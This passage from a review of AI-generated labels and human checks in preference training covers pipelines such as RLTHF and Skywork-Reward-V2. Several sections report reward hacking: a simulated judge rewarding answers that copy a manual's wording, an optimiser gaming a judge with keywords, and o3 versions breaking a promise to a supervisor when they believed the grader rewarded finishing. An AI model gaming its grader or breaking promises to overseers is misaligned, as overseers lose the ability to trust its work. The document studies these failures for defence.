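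Correcting a systematic error takes human labels that show its direction. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, points out that most noise-robust methods are designed for random or worst-case errors instead. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea behind prediction-powered inference to the loss itself:

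$$\hat L=\frac1N\sum_{\text{judge pairs}}\ell(\hat y_i)-\frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}}w_i\big[\ell(\hat y_i)-\ell(y_i)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the DPO loss, and *ŷ*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are again the judge's and the human labels. The second term subtracts the average amount by which the judge's errors change the loss on the *n* human-labelled pairs. The weights *w*ᵢ are 1 if both sets of pairs come from the same source, and otherwise adjust for how likely each pair is in the judge's set. With human labels on 300 random pairs, the company would find that the judge favours the longer answer 14 percentage points too often, and would correct the rate from 64% to 50%, plus or minus about 4 points.

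Xia and colleagues report that this beats simply mixing the two kinds of label. In one of their tests, a small judge adjusted to favour long summaries agreed with the target labels only 63% of the time. However, the target labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5 rather than people. They also covered 20% of the data by default, twice the company's share of human labels.

Length bias varies between judges, so a team can't assume that its own judge favours long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers padded with filler. Three preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o was almost neutral. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove this bias, preferred short wrong answers to longer correct ones.

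### What confident labels leave out

Dropping doubtful labels also changes which outputs the model learns from. On single answers, the company's threshold of 0.98 keeps half of the calibration set but only 8 of its 21 unsupported answers. If the company accepts only "supported" verdicts, none of the accepted labels will correctly mark an answer as unsupported. Filtering also tends to remove outputs that people disagree about, as Jung and colleagues found with preference pairs.

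*AutoMalDesc* (2025), which labels malicious computer scripts, reports that thresholds above 90% removed up to about 35% of the samples and made the rest less varied. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a failed attempt to teach a model to state its confidence. The filter had removed the low-confidence examples, and nearly all of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%. The trained model stated high confidence whether or not it was right.

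A team can look for this effect by comparing the kept outputs with a random sample drawn before filtering. It should compare topics, lengths, human labels and the confidence of a model not used for filtering. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran a different classifier on Reddit comments that GPT-4o had preselected for labelling and on random comments. The classifier's average confidence was 0.62 on the preselected comments and 0.60 on the random ones, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. So the preselected comments were hardly easier for that classifier, though they could still differ in other ways.

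If the company finds a gap, it can have people label a random 400 of the 5,000 dropped answers and count each label 12.5 times in training. This restores the original mix, which is a better reason to repeat human labels than random error is. However, a few reviewers' mistakes then have a large influence.

### Refining labels with 50 human ones

Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, improve a whole set of yes-or-no labels with very few human ones:

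1. A language model labels every item, which splits the data into a "positive" set P and a "negative" set N.
2. People label 50 items. These give estimates of θ_P and θ_N, the shares of items in P and N that are really positive.
3. A new classifier trains on both sets, with a loss that corrects for the items in the wrong set.
4. The classifier relabels all the data, and the process repeats from the third step.

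If π is the overall share of positives, the corrected loss is

$$R=\frac{(1-\theta_N)\pi R_P^+-\theta_N(1-\pi)R_P^--(1-\theta_P)\pi R_N^++\theta_P(1-\pi)R_N^-}{\theta_P-\theta_N}$$

*R*_P⁺ is the average loss on set P if every item counts as positive, and *R*_P⁻ is the average loss if every item counts as negative. *R*_N⁺ and *R*_N⁻ are the same quantities for set N. The method allows the two labels to have different error rates, which a single flip rate does not. The subtracted terms can lead to overfitting, so the method limits their effect.

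On three easier tasks, including recognising unsafe answers to questions, using 50 human labels worked about as well as knowing the exact shares. A method that keeps only confident labels did well at recognising fake news with one labeller, but did poorly on unsafe answers and Romanian satire because the first labels were too weak. On two harder tasks, classifying sentiment in posts about COVID-19 and predicting protein properties, the labels were less accurate than those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, before refinement and more accurate after it.

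The method helps little when the two sets contain nearly the same share of positives, because the formula divides by the difference between those shares. It also assumes that the positives in each set are typical of all positives. A judge that always misses one kind of answer breaks this assumption, so the classifier can learn the judge's mistake. For the company, 50 random answers would include only about 8 "not supported" verdicts, too few to estimate θ_N well. Asano and colleagues tested the method only on classification, not on training a language model with the refined labels.

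### When training rewards the labeller's mistakes

The cases so far use a fixed set of labelled outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new outputs, and any mistake that the labeller scores highly becomes more common.

Suppose 93% of the assistant's answers are supported and the company's judge accepts 87% of those. Another 1% are false answers that borrow the manual's wording, and the judge accepts them all. The remaining 6% are other false answers, of which it accepts a sixth. These figures match the judge's errors on the calibration set. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, the results are:

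| Round | Accepted by the judge | Really supported | Accepted answers that are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| 2 | 87% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 88% | 96% | 95% |
| 20 | 89% | 85% | 84% |
| 30 | 92% | 60% | 56% |

Training helps at first because it removes most false answers. Then answers that borrow the manual's wording become dominant, and quality falls while the judge's score keeps rising. Retesting the judge on the 300 old calibration answers would show no change.

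The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in real training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser found that copying certain keywords raised the judge's score more easily than doing the task well, even though it had not been pointed to this weakness. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested judges that compared expert-written and model-written sections of academic papers. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, so training on their verdicts would move a model further from expert writing.

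Removing one known bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against a reward model and subtracted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. Without the length penalty, neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared. They prove that no test on a fixed set of earlier outputs can always show whether a bias was removed or shifted to another feature, even with perfect knowledge of quality. Tests on the trained model's own outputs can show this if they track several features. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported results from such tests.

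### Asking a stronger judge when the reward model is uncertain

One defence is to recognise outputs unlike those on which the reward model was trained. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, train a reward model that compares two answers and returns an estimated lead *g* for the first. They divide it by an uncertainty *u*:

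$$p=\frac{g}{u},\qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

The vector φ is the model's internal representation of the pair. The matrix Σ, computed from the training pairs, makes *u* larger for pairs that differ from those in training, and the constant λ sets the strength of this effect. So *u* measures uncertainty from gaps in the training data, not disagreement among people.

If *u* is below a threshold, training uses *p*. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1 compares the answers, and training uses a large lead for the winner or a lead of zero for a tie. The language model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if its average lead over the other three is positive.

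On RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%. Sending the same number of pairs chosen at random gave 77.1%, and sending every pair gave 88.1%.

The gains after training were smaller. Llama 3.1 8B won 28.1% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark after training with the reward model alone, and 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Sending the judge a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. But sending it 6% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, which is worse than using no judge, so chance differences between runs may be about as large as the gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that people could handle the most uncertain pairs instead.

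### Models that learn what their grader rewards

Uncertainty scores can't detect flaws that the reward model and judge share. A model may also learn to predict what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents stated the reverse.

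In a coding test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 other measurements of coding style, the grader's supposed preferences also gained influence during training, while the way the model resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The evidence for this increase comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably.

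If the result holds more widely, even training on better labels might improve a model's behaviour only on prompts that look like tests. Human checks should therefore include outputs from ordinary use, where nothing in the prompt suggests a test.

### When fresh human checks are due

The company can run the first check before any training. It can have the assistant write 16 answers to each of 100 questions, pick the answer to each question that the labeller scores highest, and ask people to compare it blind with a random answer. If people judge the top-scoring answers to be worse than the random ones, training against the labeller will probably make the assistant worse.

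During training, people should check new outputs after the first few rounds and then at regular intervals. In the invented example, a random 100 accepted answers would contain about 2 false ones at the start, 5 after ten rounds and 16 after twenty. Chance could easily explain the rise to 5 but not the rise to 16. People should also run an extra check whenever the labeller, its prompt or a penalty changes, when the score rises rapidly, or when answer length, expressed confidence or the reward model's uncertainty shifts noticeably.

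If the check fails, the company should stop training, recalibrate or retrain the labeller on the fresh labels, and return to an earlier version of the assistant. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. At \$3 per label, each check of 100 answers costs \$300. The company has already assigned all 1,000 of its human labels, so it needs to budget separately for these checks before it starts training.

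## What complete pipelines have achieved

Several teams have built complete pipelines, from automatic labels through targeted human checks to a trained model, and report needing far fewer human labels. The significance of these results depends on what each team counted as a correct label, because many experiments use a model's judgments in place of people's. It also depends on what the pipeline was compared with, since a simpler design might have worked as well with the same number of human labels.

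### Correcting labels that a reward model contradicts

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a pipeline from Microsoft that uses a reward model to find preference pairs with wrong labels. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The pipeline works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair, following a short task description and a list of criteria.
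2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, the researchers subtract its score for the labelled loser from its score for the labelled winner.
3. They rank the pairs by this lead. A large lead means that the reward model agrees with the label, and a negative lead means that it contradicts a label it was trained on.
4. They swap the labels with the most negative leads without asking anyone. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking, up to 4% of the pairs per round.
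5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the automatic labels with large leads. The researchers leave out a band of doubtful labels between the two groups, which they narrow in later rounds.
6. The process repeats from the ranking step. After the last round, the reward model labels the whole dataset.

A reward model can contradict some of its training labels because it fits all of them with a single scoring function. Suppose GPT-4o nearly always picks the answer that mentions the manual's exclusions, but mistakenly picks the other answer in a few pairs. The reward model learns the common pattern and applies it to those pairs too. If it scores the labelled winner 1.2 and the loser 2.0, the difference is −0.8, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the label a probability of only 0.31.

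Like other software that looks for label errors, the reward model misses mistakes that recur throughout the data, and it gives the wrong labels a large lead. Before the first round, people check some of the labels with large leads, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data. The check can reveal that a labeller has misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a rarer mistake.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o was 74.7% accurate on separate test pairs, while the reward model reached 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the training pairs. A reward model trained on the fully relabelled dataset reached 91.8%. On the TL;DR summaries, GPT-4o was 78.8% accurate, and the reward model reached 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the training pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on the fully relabelled dataset.

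These small percentages still amount to many labels. Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, which for HH-RLHF is about 40,000 pairs. People labelled about 1,600 of them per round, or roughly 9,700 over six rounds, which is 24% of that quarter. Using only an eighth of the dataset seemed to limit the accuracy the method could reach, and that eighth is about 20,000 pairs, twice the company's 10,000.

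Part of the gain must come from the automatic swaps and from what the reward model learned from the human corrections and applied to other pairs. GPT-4o was wrong on about a quarter of the HH-RLHF pairs, so if people relabelled 6% of the pairs and found a mistake in every one, their corrections would only raise accuracy from about 75% to 81%.

The next table shows the effect of removing parts of the method. In these tests, the weaker GPT-4o mini produced the first labels, and each version ran for five rounds.

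| Version | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no band left out | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Retraining without people and adding human labels for a fifth of the pairs in the quarter both gained almost nothing. The researchers removed the repetition and the omitted band together, so the table can't show which matters more. In separate tests, repeating each human label four times worked better than using it once or eight times. Spreading the labels over several rounds was up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once. Very small rounds brought no clear further benefit, so Xu and colleagues suggest two rounds or a similarly small number.

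This table also gives reason to doubt the comparison with random checks. Xu and colleagues report that each targeted label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Random checks must therefore have raised accuracy by about 1 point on HH-RLHF and 2 points on TL;DR. But targeted checks also gained only about 1 point when the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful ones, and they don't mention either step when describing the random baseline. Most of the advantage may therefore come from how the pipeline uses human labels, rather than from which pairs people label. A fair test would apply both steps to the random labels too.

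### What stood in for the human annotators

Xu and colleagues used the human choices already recorded in the two public datasets instead of collecting new labels for these rounds. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The resulting labels served as the "human" answers in each round and as the standard for measuring accuracy.

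They had a sensible reason to change the labels, because both datasets contain many careless ones and the pipeline would send exactly those pairs to its annotators. But the reported accuracy now measures how well one reward model reproduces the preferences of another. A reward model had already learned those preferences, and the swapping removed much of the disagreement and carelessness found in real human labels. A model that matched the changed labels perfectly would contradict the original annotators on a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs. Real reviewers would make some mistakes on the hard pairs that the pipeline selects, and the pipeline would then repeat each mistake four times.

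The researchers also used the labels to train a small language model, Qwen2.5 3B, with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 4,000 test prompts per dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after swapping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
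| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

RLTHF beat the "fully human" labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points. With 4,000 prompts, each difference has a margin of error of about 2 points, not counting chance differences between training runs. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute the lead to their method leaving out noisy labels. However, a reward model produced the winning labels and a language model judged the results, so people might not reach the same verdicts.

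Researchers in this area often use a model's judgments as the standard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as its "gold-standard judge", both to train smaller judges on about 164,000 examples and to evaluate the results. This gives researchers a consistent standard for any number of new outputs, but their conclusions apply to human preferences only to the extent that the model's judgments match those preferences.

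### From human labels to 26 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labellers. Their company, Skywork, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models, and label quality varied widely.

In the first stage, language models describe each pair, including the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is and how to judge it. Annotators correct these descriptions and choose the better answer. They must use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may also consult language models on other questions, but they make the final decision themselves.

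The pipeline then goes through eight rounds. In each round, a reward model trains on labels from LLM judges and takes a test on the human-labelled pairs. For each of those pairs, the pipeline fetches similar pairs that still need a reliable label, and it fetches more where the reward model did badly. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, the number of new pairs is

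$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in eight similar ones, and a pair with *p* = 0.7 brings in three. LLM judges label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each judge votes several times, and the pipeline combines the results across judges.

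Like RLTHF, this method concentrates on the reward model's weak points, but it finds them by comparing the model's judgements with human labels. It can therefore detect a mistake that the model makes with high confidence, provided the human-labelled pairs include an example of it.

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human checks. If the best reward model gives the original label a probability above 0.5, the pair keeps that label. Otherwise, LLM judges decide. A further filter uses a second reward model trained only on the human-labelled pairs. The filter keeps a pair if this model and either the judges or the best reward model agree with the original label. In total, 26 million pairs remained.

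A threshold of 0.5 is much looser than the company's 0.90 and lets many errors through. In a random sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept. If that rate held for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million labels. Liu and colleagues don't give the size of the sample.

Even so, the main reward model trained on the data, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. On preference pairs that Skywork had held back, the 8-billion-parameter model's choices matched people's 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

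An outside test was less favourable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tried the 8-billion-parameter model's scores as labels for its own training data. The reward model had beaten the paper's LLM judge on RewardBench 2, but models fine-tuned on its labels became significantly worse in early experiments, so the paper used the judge. Benchmark accuracy is therefore not enough to choose a labeller for training data. However, the paper gives no figures for this, and Skywork's own experiments had the opposite result. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after reinforcement learning with the new reward model, and 34.4 with the best older one.

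### What people added

Liu and colleagues measured how much each part contributed in the first of the eight rounds. Labels from LLM judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the judges' prompts raised the score 0.9 points above plain AI labelling.

The way people worked made a large difference. In a second test, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

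| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the description of the pair and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from human labelling without guidelines or tools may be chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large to be chance. People who read two answers without such help may hardly improve the data, which is a strong argument for defining the label carefully before paying for more labels.

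These two tests cover only one round, but Liu and colleagues also ran a version without human guidance through all eight rounds. The next table shows average benchmark scores from an early version of the data. "Swapped" means the training set also includes the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

| Round | No curation | AI only | AI only, swapped | With people | With people, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
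| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The version with people finished 4.8 points ahead, or 8.5 points ahead with the swapped pairs included. Reversing the rejected labels helped only when people had guided the curation, which suggests that the AI-only version often rejected correct labels. The gap may understate the value of the human labels, because the AI-only version worked on pairs that the human-guided pipeline had collected.

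Better judges could narrow the gap. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to repeat the AI-only version with the strongest models of 2025. A panel of every judge from the project, including later ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the main reward model. Judges of that quality would probably have added more than 0.1 points, and current models are much stronger still.

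The human labels also contain some AI judgement, because for many objective questions a language model had marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed that such suggestions can strongly shift people's labels. In another of Skywork's comparisons, LLM judges with human examples matched the human labels on 93% of objective pairs, while people without language models matched them on 81%. This comparison favours methods that use language models, because the people who made the human labels had used them too.

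The human work was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of them unpaid co-authors of the paper, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at \$0.10 to \$0.70 each. That is about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, for \$8,000 to \$80,000 in total. These labels make up less than half a percent of the final dataset, but they are about 100 times the company's budget of 1,000 labels. The annotators started with objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the results are weak evidence about questions on which people disagree.

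### A pipeline that leaves out the numbers

Pathak and Kumar's pipeline, from December 2025, comes closest to explicitly combining all the parts. Small language models label the errors in each output, and the pipeline accepts a label only if they agree. It leaves doubtful or risky cases to people, then uses the corrected labels for supervised training and a reward model.

The main measure is a stability index, which is lower when a model answers rephrased questions more consistently. The table compares the final model with two others.

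| Model | Stability index | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.41 | 72% |
| RLHF | 0.33 | 81% |
| Full pipeline | 0.18 | 92% |

It is encouraging that both measures improved, because consistency alone could mean repeating the same wrong answer. But Pathak and Kumar don't name the models or give the number of outputs, the confidence thresholds, the number of human checks or any margins of error, so nobody could repeat the experiment or judge how reliable these figures are. They also don't test the pipeline with one part removed, so the gain could come from the automatic labels, the human checks or simply more training.

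A more serious problem is that the model may have learned the right answers to the test questions during training. The researchers first tested the baseline models and collected the prompts that led to inconsistent or wrong answers. They labelled and corrected those cases, trained on them, and then tested the new model on the original test set and on new rephrasings. Even the new rephrasings could cover the same facts as the training data. A test on entirely different questions would show whether the model had become more reliable in general.

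*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), which describes a smaller pipeline, does report how its accepted labels compare with human ones. It trains models to correct grammar and keeps an automatic preference label only if all three LLM votes agree. Four annotators then judged 50 kept and 50 discarded pairs. Where the annotators reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the kept labels and 57.9% of the discarded ones. Given the sample size, these percentages must represent 24 of 31 and 11 of 19 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. The human consensus contradicted nearly a quarter of the unanimous LLM labels it was compared with, so agreement among the LLM judges did not guarantee a correct label here either.

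### When a small model's labels are good enough

A complicated pipeline is harder to justify if a simple one works as well. Tao and Li tested a very simple one in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (ICLR 2025), using about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They trained a model with only 125 million parameters on the human labels for half of the pairs, then used it to label the other half. They then trained larger models with DPO on that second half, once with the small model's labels and once with the original human labels.

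A separate reward model scored the results. OPT 1.3B, an older open model from Meta, scored 4.84 with the small model's labels and 4.63 with human ones. Six other models, with up to 13 billion parameters, also scored higher with the small model's labels. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, the two versions won about equally often.

This result is surprising because the small model's labels matched the human ones only 60.6% of the time. One reason is that the small model's mistakes were mostly on pairs of similar answers. Where its labels differed from the human ones, the scoring model gave the small model's choice the higher score in 44% of cases. When the researchers instead flipped human labels at random until the same share matched the originals, OPT 1.3B scored only 3.91. Systematic errors can therefore do less harm than random ones if they occur where the choice hardly matters,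 but a consistent bias towards longer answers also affects pairs where the choice is important.

The other part of the explanation is that the original HH-RLHF labels are a weak baseline. In the RLTHF experiments, the model trained on them with DPO won only 51% of comparisons with the model before DPO, so the training hardly improved it.

The evidence that the small model's labels are as good as human labels is stronger than the evidence that they are better. In five further random splits of the data, OPT 1.3B averaged 4.81 with the small model's labels and 4.67 with human labels, but variation between splits could explain the difference. No people judged the outputs. The method also needs human labels to train the small model, and the main experiment used 50,000.

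The small model still worked as a labeller with far fewer human labels. With human labels for a random sixteenth of the data, about 6,250 pairs, OPT 1.3B scored 4.31 with the small model's labels and 4.37 with human ones. This is the same 6% share as in RLTHF, but without targeting, repeated labels or several rounds. The two studies use different measures, so they can't show which method is better. They suggest, though, that a small labeller trained on human labels for a random sample should be the standard comparison for any targeted pipeline.

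*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a probe on a model's activations to label HH-RLHF. The probe learned from about 500 human labels, while the comparison used 50,000. The researchers then trained models with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. In a small human evaluation, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons with the one trained on the original labels. This result depends heavily on the training method. With ordinary DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels lost to the one trained on the original labels, though it clearly beat one trained on random labels.

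### The studies compared

| Study | Human labels | Main result | Who or what judged it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 6–7% of pairs, taken from existing data | Accuracy up from 75% to 90% and from 79% to 88% | Labels changed by a reward model; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No real annotators; random checks used more simply |
| Liu and colleagues | Perhaps 80,000–120,000 | Score of 83.0 with people, 74.5 without | Benchmarks, with some human checks | Older judges; mostly objective pairs |
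| Pathak and Kumar | Not stated | Factual consistency up from 72% to 92% | Reference answers | Possible training on test questions; no sample sizes |
| Tao and Li | 6,250–50,000, chosen at random | About equal to full human labelling | Reward models and GPT-4 | Original human labels are a low standard |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* | About 500 | Won 76% against 50,000 original labels | People, in a small test | Lost to the original labels with DPO |

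None of these studies compares targeted human checks with an equal number of random ones while keeping everything else the same and having people judge the result. The company could do this on a small scale by training one labeller on 300 of its targeted labels and another on 300 random labels. It would repeat and filter the labels in the same way for both, then test both labellers on a separate random sample. With so few labels, the test would detect only a large difference, but a small one wouldn't justify a complicated pipeline anyway.

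### What leading laboratories disclose

Leading laboratories have far more data and stronger models than these research teams, but their accounts describe principles and individual methods rather than whole pipelines.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method called ARGO, which turns a reward model's preferences into a written rubric. A language model reviews its earlier attempts and rewrites the prompt based on what worked. OpenAI applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who know its policies better. Comparing the two rubrics can show where the groups want different things, which a single score would not show. OpenAI has also disclosed that language models grade outputs during the reinforcement learning of its recent models.

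In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026), Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude, and states that the document has a crucial role in training. The constitution is much more detailed than the roughly ten principles that Bai and colleagues used for AI feedback in 2022. Its description of good behaviour is equivalent to the company's written definition of "supported", but you can't tell from a definition how often the labels based on it are wrong.

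Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the automatic labels behind a current model have been checked by a person. The laboratories may have solved some of the problems that limit the published pipelines, or they may have enough data and human labels to tolerate those problems.
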